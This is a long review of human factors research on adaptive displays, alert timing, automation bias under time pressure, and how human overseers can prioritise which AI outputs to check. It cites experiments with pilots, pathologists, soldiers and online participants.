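Removal does best when surprises are rare, but dimming does better once surprises exceed about 14 percent of emergencies. Above about 53 percent, removal is worse than no selection. Designers seldom know the true share of surprises, because past records contain few of those still to come. The averages also count every emergency equally, although the unforeseen ones may be the most dangerous. A designer who is unsure has good reason to dim items instead of removing them, unless operators have so little time that even dimmed items would slow them down too much.

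## Should the display change by itself or only when the operator asks?

Dimming helps most when the operator is busy, so a designer may want it to start only then. An adaptive display makes the change by itself, while an adaptable display waits for a command. An adaptive radar screen might dim distant aircraft when traffic gets heavy, while an adaptable one would dim them when the controller pressed a key. Automatic change gives the operator less to do at the busiest time than leaving it to the operator, but it can surprise them by moving things they have learned to find.

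### What can trigger a change

An adaptive display needs a cue for when to change. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, reviews the main options for military operators who supervise automated systems. The examples in this table are invented.

| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Event in the system | A pump stops, so its diagram opens | Designers must foresee the event |
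| Phase of the task | Landing begins, so cruise data disappears | The software can get the phase wrong |
| Model of the operator | Software predicts overload from the tasks in progress | A reliable model is costly to build |
| Measured performance | Replies slow down, so the display gets simpler | Help comes after performance has dropped |
| Signals from eyes, heart or brain | Pupils widen, so minor messages wait | Readings are noisy and vary between people |

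Operators can learn to expect a display change that always follows the same event or phase. But an event that overloads one operator may not overload another, and a phase may never begin, as happened with the last phase on Qantas Flight 32.

A model of the operator can cover situations nobody scripted, but someone still has to decide how much predicted workload is too much. Performance is easier to measure, but a measure that suits one task may not suit another, and it may update too rarely for a fast emergency. Changing the display based on performance can also create a loop, in which the software simplifies the display when the operator makes mistakes, then restores the clutter when the operator recovers, and the mistakes return.

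Body signals are available continuously and don't depend on a particular task. People's pupils widen and they blink less as mental work gets harder, but pupils also respond to light. Another signal is the brain's electrical activity, which an electroencephalogram (EEG) records through electrodes on the scalp. Cummings and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which a computer used 43 body measurements to classify people's mental state with more than 85 percent accuracy. Writing in the mid-2000s, they considered the technology unready for operational use. Even a perfect measure of workload would not identify which items the operator could do without.

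### Automatic help or delegation

The engineer William Rouse developed the case for automatic change from the 1970s onwards, under the name adaptive aiding. He argued that a computer should give more help as demands on the operator rise and less as they fall. This relieves overloaded operators but keeps them involved and in practice the rest of the time. An overloaded operator may not notice the overload, or may have no time to ask for help. According to a NASA memorandum on adaptive automation in aircraft, it could correct some existing problems but would create new ones.

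Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman, who studied how people work with automation, argued that operators should delegate tasks to software much as a manager delegates to a skilled team, sometimes giving a broad goal and sometimes detailed steps. For instance, a flight controller might ask for "the propellant leak layout", or name three trend graphs and where to put them. The operator and the software need the same model of how goals break down into tasks.

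Their main concern is unpredictability. Software that makes more decisions by itself can reduce an operator's workload, but the operator then has to work out what it is doing and why, which is unnecessary when the operator ordered the change. Delegation can take little work even in an emergency, because a crew can prepare layouts in quiet periods and call one up with a single key. But someone still has to recognise when a change is needed, and Rouse's argument is strongest when the operator is too absorbed to notice.

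Sauer, Kao and Wastell compared the two approaches in an experiment published in 2012. Thirty-six people ran a simulated industrial process with automation that changed when they asked, after particular events, or when their performance dropped. None of the three arrangements clearly led to better performance. People whose performance triggered the change reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than the others, perhaps because the help felt like a reprimand.

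Johnson, in *Teaming with Technology*, pooled experiments from 2000 to 2025 and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. Trust developed better when events or the person's state triggered the changes and people could see what was happening. These experiments mostly concern automation that takes over part of a task, so they are only indirect evidence about displays that rearrange information.

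### Holding back radio messages

In the early 2000s, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the U.S. military, ran a programme called Augmented Cognition. It aimed to make computers adapt to changes in a person's mental state. Honeywell built a "Communications Scheduler" for soldiers who might receive more radio messages than they could follow.

*Closing the Loop of an Adaptive System with Cognitive State* (Dorneich, Whitlow and colleagues, 2004) tested an early version on 12 men playing a platoon leader in a computer game. The software used signals from the brain, heart, eyes, skin and muscles to choose how to deliver each message. It then checked brain activity for signs that the player had taken the message in, and replayed it if not. With the software, players understood more messages under high workload, but they took longer to reach their objective.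 The warning tones sometimes made them stop and wait for the next message.

Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues first reported a later, outdoor trial in *Neuro-Physiologically-Driven Adaptive Automation to Improve Decision Making Under Stress* (2006) and described it more fully in *Considering Etiquette in the Design of an Adaptive System* (2012). Eight male civilians walked around a field with a computer in a backpack, wearing an EEG cap and a heart sensor. Each kept count of the people reported to him over the radio, told the right squad when to advance, and solved arithmetic problems on a handheld computer. Messages came at an average of 3.8 a minute in easy periods and 8.7 a minute in hard ones.

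When the sensors indicated high workload, the scheduler sent low-priority messages to the handheld computer as text. Urgent messages still came by radio, after a more noticeable tone. These are the results for the hard periods:

| Measure | Without the scheduler | With the scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| Correct counts | 67.4% | 95.7% |
| Right squad sent forward | 68.2% | 95.8% |
| Time to respond to an arithmetic alert | 8.6 seconds | 3.8 seconds |
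| Correct answers about low-priority messages | 30% | 0% |

The improvements in counting and commanding squads were statistically significant, but the faster response to alerts was not. The scheduler made little difference in the easy periods. The 2006 report calls the loss of awareness slight, yet participants could not answer any questions about the delayed messages because they had not had time to read them. Those messages included the participant's location and the status of other teams, which a real platoon leader might soon need.

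The trial is better evidence for delaying messages than for measuring brain activity. It compared the scheduler only with no scheduler. Message traffic more than doubled in the hard periods, so a simple message counter might have detected those periods just as well. Participants might also have done as well with a button that diverted minor messages. The sensors distinguished high workload from low with roughly 70 to 95 percent accuracy, after being calibrated the same day on the same tasks. They might be less accurate in unfamiliar work or real danger.

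### A filter for radar operators

*Visualizing AI-Supported Adaptivity in Command and Control Interfaces* (Hallenberg and Palmgren, 2025) tested whether a filter helps more as workload rises. It is a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, done with the defence company Saab, and had only six participants. Five had operational experience with military surveillance systems, and four of those had worked with airborne radar. The sixth was a human factors engineer.

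Participants searched a map of 150 symbols. Every ten seconds, black rings appeared around five new symbols, and participants had to click all five. In half the rounds, a filter enlarged three of the ringed symbols and dimmed everything else, including the other two. A real filter would probably also play down some relevant items. To raise the workload, the experimenters played a recording of letters and asked participants to notice when a letter matched the previous one or, in the hardest version, the one two places back.

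| Extra memory task | Better score with the filter | Better score without it | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Match the previous letter | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Match two letters back | 4 | 1 | 1 |

When there was no memory task, none of the six participants felt more in control with the filter than without it. In the hardest rounds, most felt more in control with it. In the rounds with a memory task, participants found every enlarged symbol, although the two dimmed ones were harder to find.

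There are too few scores to show whether the filter had an effect. If it had none, a split at least as uneven as four to one would happen by chance in about three of eight such tests. The experimenters, rather than a real AI, chose which symbols to enlarge, and the filter never enlarged an irrelevant one. The filter stayed on or off for a whole round, so the test can't show whether a display should turn a filter on by itself when workload rises.

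### When to deliver a message

Choosing when to deliver each message is also a way to prioritise. McFarlane (2002) compared four ways to time an interruption: immediately, when the person agrees to it, when software picks the moment, or at fixed times. *Support for Intelligent Interruption and Augmented Context Recovery* (Daniels, Regli and Franke, 2002) summarises the results as showing that people did best when they could negotiate the timing, except where even small delays in handling an interruption were critical.

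A little information about a waiting task can help people decide when to do it. In an experiment with 48 people doing simulated air traffic control, those who knew what kind of task was waiting put off visual tasks, which would have competed with watching the radar.

Daniels and colleagues designed a rule for Navy staff who monitor a ship's machinery while handling supply requests. An urgent alert interrupts minor work immediately, and a minor alert waits for a break in urgent work. When the alert and the current work are equally urgent, the person chooses, but the software suggests accepting the alert if both are urgent and deferring it if both are minor.

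Software can also hold a message until the operator is free or a time limit passes, which is called bounded deferral. In *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani used logs from 113 Microsoft employees to study how long office workers stay busy. The 4,803 busy periods lasted 43 seconds on average, and most ended within two minutes. For two employees, the researchers calculated that holding emails for up to four minutes would have cut alerts during busy times from 20 to 4 for one and from 80 to none for the other. Nobody experienced these delays, because the researchers calculated the results from logs.

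Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, show how to set the limit. Let c be the cost of interrupting a busy operator, λ the chance per second that the operator becomes free, and f(t) the loss from seeing the message t seconds late. Waiting another second saves λ × c on average, because the operator may become free and avoid the interruption. It costs f′(t), the rate at which the loss is growing. If that rate starts low and keeps rising, the software should hold the message until

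f′(t) = λ × c

In an invented example, a backup pump starts to overheat while the operator is dealing with another fault. Interrupting the operator carries a penalty of 20 points. The operator will be busy for another 40 seconds on average, so the chance of becoming free is 1 in 40 each second, and waiting one more second avoids an average of 20/40 = 0.5 points. Delaying the alert by t seconds loses 0.005 × t² points. This loss grows by 0.01 × t points a second, which reaches 0.5 at 50 seconds. The display should therefore wait at most 50 seconds before interrupting.

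| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Interrupt immediately | 20.0 |
| Wait up to 20 seconds | 13.6 |
| Wait up to 50 seconds | 11.4 |
| Wait up to 100 seconds | 13.0 |
| Wait until the operator is free, however long it takes | 16.0 |

The operator becomes free within the 50-second limit in about 71 percent of cases, and the software has to interrupt in the rest. If the pump's condition worsened ten times as fast, the limit would be 5 seconds.

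The limit also depends on how long the operator is likely to stay busy. If the expected time were ten minutes instead of 40 seconds, the limit would fall to about 3 seconds, because waiting would probably only postpone the interruption. Office data are therefore a poor guide to emergencies, when an operator may be busy for half an hour. The limit would be higher if the interruption were more disruptive. The formula assumes that the chance of becoming free stays the same from one second to the next, which Achloptas and Horvitz recognise as a simplification.

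Some messages lose all their value after a while, and delaying them further does no more harm. For these messages, software has to compare the best limit on the delay with waiting until the operator is free, however long that takes.

### Rules for displays that change

Designers should keep items in fixed positions. In an experiment with 27 people, a fixed menu was significantly faster to use than one that rearranged itself based on recent and frequent choices. A menu that people arranged themselves was also faster than the automatic one under some conditions, and most people preferred it. Vista avoided much of this problem by expanding panels in fixed places. Designers can also reserve one area for copies of items the software flags as urgent and leave the originals where they were.

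Accurate software makes a changing layout more worthwhile. In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* (2008), Gajos, Everitt and colleagues found that people were much more satisfied when changes were more predictable and accurate. Greater accuracy also improved their performance and led them to use the adaptive part more.

Operators need to see that a change has happened and what it was. Before the filter test, Hallenberg and Palmgren showed four operators a screen divided into several windows. The operators could follow an automatic change in one window, found changes in two at once confusing, and lost track completely when three changed together. When a list of targets reordered itself, they wanted arrows showing how far each target had moved, and they wanted the target they were examining to stay selected. A display can meet these needs by making one change at a time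 and leaving a mark for anyone who was looking elsewhere.

The operators also wanted a way to overrule the software or turn it off. An override should take one action, like choosing from Vista's menu of displays, and the software should not reverse it a few seconds later. People differ in how much control they want. When 18 people tried a list of recommended conference events, some liked automatic updates and others preferred to control them. A designer can offer both, or have the software propose a change that the operator accepts with one key.

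The display should return to normal more slowly than it changed. In the outdoor trial, the scheduler kept diverting minor messages after workload fell, until the participant had read the waiting ones and pressed a button. Dorneich and colleagues chose this rule because switching back and forth would be confusing, and a new radio message might make no sense to someone who had not read the earlier ones. A display that reacts to a workload score could similarly start dimming when the score rises above 80 and stop only after it has stayed below 50 for 30 seconds. This works like the deadband that prevents repeated alarms.

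A slow return can also keep information from an operator who never gets a quiet moment, as happened to the men who knew nothing about their delayed messages. Each held message therefore needs its own time limit, after which the software should deliver it even if the operator is still busy.

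## How does time pressure change the way people use an AI's advice?

Unlike a display that only dims aircraft or holds back messages, an AI decision aid helps the operator interpret the data by giving an assessment, a ranking or a recommendation. People usually rely on such an aid more when time is short, because checking its answer takes time. How much harm this does depends on how often the aid is wrong, what kind of help it gives and when the advice arrives.

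### From evidence to recommendation

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided automation into four stages: selecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. If a hospital patient's blood pressure is falling, a first-stage aid highlights the blood pressure, a second-stage aid reports that sepsis is likely, and a third-stage aid recommends antibiotics. A fourth-stage system would go beyond advice and start the antibiotics itself.

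Each stage saves the doctor more work but makes the aid's reasoning harder to check. A doctor who sees the falling blood pressure still has to think of sepsis but can also consider bleeding, whereas one who sees only "give antibiotics" has to work backwards to find out why.

Automation bias is the tendency to act on a machine's advice, or on the absence of it, without enough checking. It leads to two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines for clinicians. In a commission error, a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an omission error, the clinician fails to act because the aid didn't flag a problem. The clinicians who missed more conditions when an AI withheld its prediction made omission errors. Commission errors resemble too much compliance with alarms, and omission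 errors resemble too much reliance on them, but an alarm mostly directs attention, whereas advice can replace a clinician's own diagnosis.

### Wrong advice for pilots and commanders

In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can require opposite responses, so a pilot who misjudges the problem can make it worse. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display, which described the icing, and nine had a command display, which showed them what to do.

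Pilots with a status or command display handled icing better than unaided pilots when the information was accurate, and worse when it was inaccurate. Inaccurate information hurt performance most with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. According to the study, status displays may be the better choice unless designers can assume that the aid is perfectly reliable.

An invented example shows how reliability affects that choice. Suppose a command display gains 20 points when it is right and loses 40 when it is wrong, while a status display gains or loses 15. If both are right 90 percent of the time, the command display averages 14 points and the status display 12. At 80 percent, the averages are 8 and 9, and at 70 percent they are 2 and 6.

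Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman reported a similar difference in 2007. They had 18 people make quick decisions about which units should attack which targets in a simulated command task. One aid only organised the information, and others helped choose the action. Reliable aids sped up decisions. When a usually reliable aid made a mistake, accuracy suffered more if the aid helped choose the action. Mistakes by less reliable aids lowered accuracy with both kinds of aid.

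In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, people tended to do better with more automation while it worked, but worse when it broke down and they had to take over. On a scale from −1 to +1, where +1 means that people always did better with more automation, the averages were +0.51 and −0.34. The gap was wider in the six experiments that compared aids supplying information with aids choosing actions, at +0.68 and −0.90. These figures come from rankings, so they measure how consistent the pattern was but not how much performance changed.

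Only three of the 18 experiments used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict performance in complex workplaces, because they think complex systems are essentially unpredictable and fundamentally different from simple ones.

Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found that professional controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with reliable automation than without it, but did significantly worse when the automation was imperfect. There was a weak trend towards worse performance when the automation missed conflicts than when it gave false alarms.

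### Puzzles against the clock

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) measured how time pressure changes the way people use an AI's advice. In the study, 316 people recruited online prescribed medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a set of rules to the aliens' symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a second-best one 20 percent of the time and a wrong one 20 percent of the time. A second-best choice earned half a point, so someone who always agreed with the AI would score 70 percent.

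Some participants saw the recommendation, with a short explanation, before they answered. Others answered first, then saw it and could change their answers. Half of the participants worked with timers on the screen. One timer counted down a recommended 60 seconds for each puzzle and turned red at zero, but participants could continue after that.

| Condition | Score | Seconds per puzzle | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong or second-best |
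|---|---|---|---|
| No timers, no AI | 66% | 86 | – |
| No timers, advice first | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| No timers, own answer first | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Timers, no AI | 51% | 44 | – |
| Timers, advice first | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Timers, own answer first | 76% | 55 | 44% |

Time pressure made people who saw the advice first much more likely to accept a poor recommendation, but their score hardly fell because the AI was usually right. Unaided people scored only 51 percent under time pressure, well below the AI's 70 percent, so it was reasonable for people in a hurry to give its advice more weight. Heavier reliance is a bias only if it goes beyond what the difference in accuracy justifies.

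Whether people should see the advice before or after answering depends on how much harm delay does. At the average speeds with timers, someone who saw the advice first would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and score about 22 points, while someone who answered first would finish about 22 and score about 17. This favours early advice when a queue of similar cases is waiting. For a single urgent decision, answering first took 14 seconds longer and the score was only 2 points higher, which could be due to chance. If a wrong decision loses 100 points, the extra time is worthwhile only if each second of delay loses less than about 0.14 points.

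People who agreed too readily with the AI in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the next ten. On hard puzzles with timers, these people scored about 55 percent when they saw the advice first and 70 percent when they answered before seeing it. The others scored about the same either way, but were faster when they saw the advice first. This comparison was exploratory, so it needs a new test.

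The half of the participants who relied less on the AI did better than either the AI alone or unaided people, which is unusual. Guo and Spiess cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

Habits formed under pressure can also persist. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off every five minutes. Once participants had worked with timers, they kept working in much the same way without them.

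### When the pressure falls

A deadline can shorten the time people have to study a case before the AI's advice arrives or the time they have to reconsider afterwards. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied these two periods separately. People who had longer to make the final decision were more likely to follow the AI. The effect of having more time before the advice depended on the task.

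When people have already chosen an answer before they see the AI's advice, a short deadline can make them rely on the advice less, because changing their answer takes thought. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people who saw the advice first could save time by accepting it. Time pressure may therefore make people more likely to stick with whichever answer comes first, their own or the AI's.

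In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, participants judged whether two faces matched, saw a facial recognition system's decision and then gave a final answer. They changed their answers in 17.7 percent of trials under high time pressure, 17.0 percent under medium and 14.8 percent under low. People who had to rush their first answer may be less confident in it and so more willing to change it. The extra changes came with gains in accuracy, so relying more on the system helped participants.

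People can follow advice more often without following it blindly. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which having enough time after receiving advice helped people evaluate it better and made them less likely to accept it without question. Extra time could lead people to accept more good advice and less bad advice, which a count of how often they agreed with the AI would not show.

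### Pathologists with ten seconds

Results from puzzles and face matching may not apply to experts working in their own field. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) tested 28 people who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images. Some genetic tests are reliable only if a sample contains enough tumour DNA, so a wrong estimate can lead to the wrong treatment.

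Two weeks later, the participants judged the same images again with help from a real AI model. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half of the images appeared with a ten-second countdown on the screen.

| | Average error without AI | Average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| No countdown | 13.6 points | 11.7 points |
| Ten-second countdown | 15.3 points | 12.2 points |

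The AI reduced the average error in the estimates, and this benefit appeared to persist under the deadline. But the results look worse when judged by the threshold for one common test, which requires at least 25 percent tumour cells. In 38 of 560 judgements, or about 7 percent, participants whose first estimate was on the correct side of the threshold followed the AI to the wrong side. In only 29 did they follow it from the wrong side to the correct one.

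The 7 percent figure understates how persuasive the AI's wrong answers were, because the 560 judgements include those in which the AI was right. But an expert may give a different estimate two weeks later even without an AI, so the AI may not have caused all 38 errors.

There were 19 of these errors with the countdown and 19 without it. They averaged 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases and such a wide spread, that difference could easily be due to chance.

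The stronger evidence that time pressure has an effect comes from how far participants moved towards the AI's estimate. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same experiment and found that, on average, participants moved 48 percent of the way from their own first estimate to the AI's without the countdown, and 54 percent with it. Even this small shift can change a decision. If a pathologist's first estimate is 20 percent and the AI's is 30, moving 48 percent of the way gives 24.8, just below the threshold, and moving 54 percent gives 25.4, just above it.

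Pathologists normally feel time pressure because many samples are waiting, not because a clock is counting down, so they may react differently at work than they would to a countdown. Earlier findings also conflict. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and a 2022 study in which they relied on it less.

### Experience and language models

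More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. So did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates, though that link was weaker. Participants who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. These losses look much bigger than the pathologists' 7 percent partly because they count only cases with wrong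 advice.

In a much smaller study, *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians agreed with an AI's predictions 86 percent of the time on average, and those with more experience agreed more often. Ten people are too few to overturn the larger results, but a designer shouldn't assume that senior staff will catch the AI's errors.

Language models add another difficulty because they can express a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. A randomised trial cited in the paper on psychologists found that doctors using a language model showed automation bias even when the model was wrong. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes two earlier trials of GPT-4, OpenAI's main model in 2023. In one, access to the model did not significantly improve doctors' reasoning about written cases, although the model did well by itself.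 In the other, doctors improved modestly. In the paper's own experiment, an AI made suggestions during a simulated consultation while doctors were still gathering information. This experiment also found a sign of overreliance.

Newer models are right more often, so following them is more often correct. But the command task showed that the rare mistakes of a usually reliable aid can be the most damaging.

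A trial with real patients had a different result. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's assistance. A computer could barely tell the two sets apart, and there were no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The doctors apparently weren't copying the chatbot's assessments. But the chatbot could still have influenced a few individual decisions, and the doctors may have made little use of it.

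In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a language-model chat assistant or an ordinary dashboard for three manufacturing tasks of increasing complexity. The assistant reduced mental workload and sped up the less demanding tasks, but both advantages shrank as the tasks got harder. Neither tool was consistently more accurate. A chat assistant may therefore save the least time on problems like a complicated plant fault.

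Most trials also reveal little about how reliance develops over months of use. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. Early mistakes can make people sceptical of later advice, while a long run of correct answers can make them stop checking.

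### Which forms of advice suit a short deadline?

| Form of advice | Main benefit | Does the benefit survive a short deadline? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the person's own judgement | Saves time | Yes for online participants, but they accept more poor advice |
| After the person's own judgement | Less agreement with poor advice | Yes for online participants, at a cost of about 14 seconds a puzzle |
| Only on request | May make people think first | Not established |
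| With the AI's confidence | Shows which advice is doubtful | Not established |
| Assessment instead of recommendation | Less harm when the aid is wrong | Yes for pilots in simulated icing |
| Highlighted evidence | People can check it and add what they know | Not established |

In Swaroop and colleagues' study, asking people to answer before seeing the AI's advice made a clear difference to overreliance only when they were timed. Without timers, the gap between overreliance rates of 36 and 41 percent could have been due to chance. However, the method requires two judgements, and an operator with ten seconds may have time for only one.

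Swaroop and colleagues did not test how people under time pressure use AI advice that they get only when they ask for it, but they suggest doing so. An absorbed operator may not think to ask, as with a display that changes only on command, and an operator who is confidently wrong has even less reason to ask.

A confidence figure could help a hurried operator decide which advice to check, but it is one more item to read and helps only if the AI's confidence matches its accuracy. Neither Swaroop and colleagues nor Rosbach and colleagues tested such figures. The closest evidence comes from likelihood alarms, whose extra levels prevented needless repairs but did not significantly reduce missed faults.

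Guo and Spiess prefer highlighted evidence to a recommendation because the operator can combine it with knowledge that the computer lacks. A language model that only picks out existing items cannot invent a fact, as one that summarises a case might, but it can still mislead by leaving something out. Neither Guo and Spiess's simulation nor the house-price experiment involved an emergency.

Operators also need time to turn evidence into an action, so a very reliable recommendation, such as "pull up", is better when the right response hardly varies. When the right response depends on the cause, as with icing, an assessment gives the operator a better chance of noticing a mistake.

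Training may help operators keep checking advice when time is short. Hou and colleagues describe a simulated heart emergency in which paramedics under high stress still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, although their communication and their memory of the case got worse. Operators might be more likely to check an AI's advice in an emergency if they have rehearsed a specific quick check, such as comparing the advice with one independent reading, than if they have only been told to be careful.

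## Which of an AI aid's outputs should its overseer see first?

The overseer of an AI aid is responsible for catching and correcting its errors, but the aid can produce outputs much faster than the overseer can check them. A quick check helps only if the overseer gets to the wrong output in time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave subject experts 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 answers, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check everything anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

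*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two jobs an overseer may have. In a handover, the overseer takes control when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the overseer must notice that an output is wrong although the AI seems to be working normally. A handover usually comes with a signal, but an undetected error doesn't, so the overseer needs another way to decide where to look. The methods for ranking readings and alarms can be adapted to rank an AI's outputs.

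### Scoring an output for review

Suppose an output is wrong with probability p, an uncorrected error would cause a loss L, and a reviewer who looks at a wrong output fixes it with probability r. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With a review, it is p × L × (1 − r), because the reviewer misses some errors. The difference is what the review is worth:

review score = p × L × r

The score, like EVRI, is zero if looking at the item can't change the result, for example because it is too late to correct an error.

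In this invented example, an overseer has ten minutes and three outputs to check:

| Output | Chance of error | Loss if uncorrected | Chance the reviewer fixes it | Review time | Review score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 10 | 0.8 | 2 minutes | 2.4 |
| B | 0.02 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 8 minutes | 10 |
| C | 0.10 | 50 | 0.8 | 3 minutes | 4 |

An overseer who starts with the most likely errors reviews A and C, which are worth 6.4 in total, and then has five minutes left, which is not enough to review B. The best choice is A and B, which take exactly ten minutes and are worth 12.4. B and C would be worth 14 but would take 11 minutes.

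Ranking by score per minute doesn't work here either, because it puts C first, at 1.33 points a minute, and after C only A still fits. With a handful of outputs, a computer can compare every set that fits in the available time. Ranking by score per minute usually comes close to the best result when there are dozens of short reviews.

The estimates don't have to be exact, because A and B remain the best choice as long as B's chance of error is above 0.8 percent. But reviewing outputs like B is discouraging, because 49 of 50 are correct and the reviewer fixes only half of the errors, so 99 of 100 reviews change nothing. An overseer who sees only the 2 percent chance of error may start skipping such outputs, as people do with alarms that are mostly false. Showing the possible loss alongside that chance would explain why the output is at the top of the list.

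The formula also leaves out the chance that a reviewer changes a correct output to a wrong one. If reviewers wrongly overturned 1 percent of correct outputs like B, and each of those mistakes also caused a loss of 1,000, reviewing B would add an expected loss of 9.8 and almost cancel the gain of 10.

### What the sorting signals miss

Software has to use the signals it has to estimate the chance of an error, the loss it would cause and the chance of fixing it. Each common signal leaves out something relevant to those estimates.

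| Signal | What it helps to estimate | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The aid's stated confidence | Chance of error | Confident mistakes |
| Disagreement between models | Chance of error | Mistakes the models share |
| Unfamiliar input | Chance of error | Mistakes on cases that look ordinary |
| Stakes | Loss | How likely an error is |
| Reversibility | Loss | Damage that nobody notices in time to undo |
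| Deadline | Whether a review can still help | How much the output matters |

An aid's stated confidence is the easiest signal to collect, but it is useful only if it matches the aid's accuracy. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested language models on recorded human decisions in five fields, including loan approval and autonomous driving. The models misjudged their own accuracy in different ways. They also varied widely in how they weighed acting against passing a case to a person, and neither size nor architecture predicted this. An organisation that replaces its model therefore can't assume that the old confidence threshold still works, because outputs marked "90 percent sure" might be wrong one time in ten with the old model and three in ten with the new one.

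The aid's account of its reasoning has a similar weakness, because it comes from the system that may have made the mistake. If a model has overlooked a patient's allergy, its explanation will probably leave out the allergy too, and may still read well. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, asked a small language model, GPT-5-mini, to accept or reject papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The model recommended accepting 2,166 of 2,246 papers that the conference had rejected. Checking whether the model had given reasons would have done little to help an overseer find the bad recommendations.

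Reading the AI's account first can also bias the overseer towards its view. Tan and colleagues recommend asking for the person's judgement before showing the AI's reasons. Similarly, in Swaroop and colleagues' timed puzzles, people overrelied on the AI less when they answered first. The account is still worth checking for false facts and contradictions, but at least one of the signals used to choose what gets reviewed should come from outside the aid.

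Deadlines are easier to calculate than confidence. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a measure from power grids called the Last Time To Decide, which is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. Suppose an overloaded line will disconnect itself in 15 minutes and the AI's proposed remedy takes six minutes to work. The operator has to decide within nine minutes, and if checking the proposal takes four minutes, the operator has to start checking within five.

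The time available varies even for the same kind of decision. Air traffic supervisors divide airspace into sectors, each with its own controllers. They may plan a change of sectors one or two hours ahead, but have only minutes if a controller falls ill. A list sorted only by deadline would put every sudden change first, including those that hardly matter.

### Sending cases to people with limited time

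Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that trains a system to hand a case to a person when the person is more likely to be right. Its basic form treats each case separately and assumes that someone is always free to take it. If the system defers 200 cases an hour and the staff can handle 20, it also has to choose which 20 to show them.

Assigning each case on arrival to the best available person can waste that person's time, according to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Suppose a senior reviewer is right 90 percent of the time on any case, while a junior reviewer is right 85 percent of the time on easy cases and 60 percent on hard ones. Two easy cases arrive, followed by two hard ones, and each reviewer can take two. If the senior reviewer takes the first two, the pair will get an average of 3.0 cases right. If the senior reviewer waits for the hard ones,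 the average rises to 3.5.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to account for how serious different errors are and for limits on each expert's workload. Standard methods also need every expert's answer to every training case, which few organisations have. AlphaGalileo's *Optimising Human–AI collaboration to reduce clinical workload and improve cancer diagnostic accuracy* describes a method for cancer diagnosis that can learn when some experts' answers are missing and avoids overloading the most accurate pathologists.

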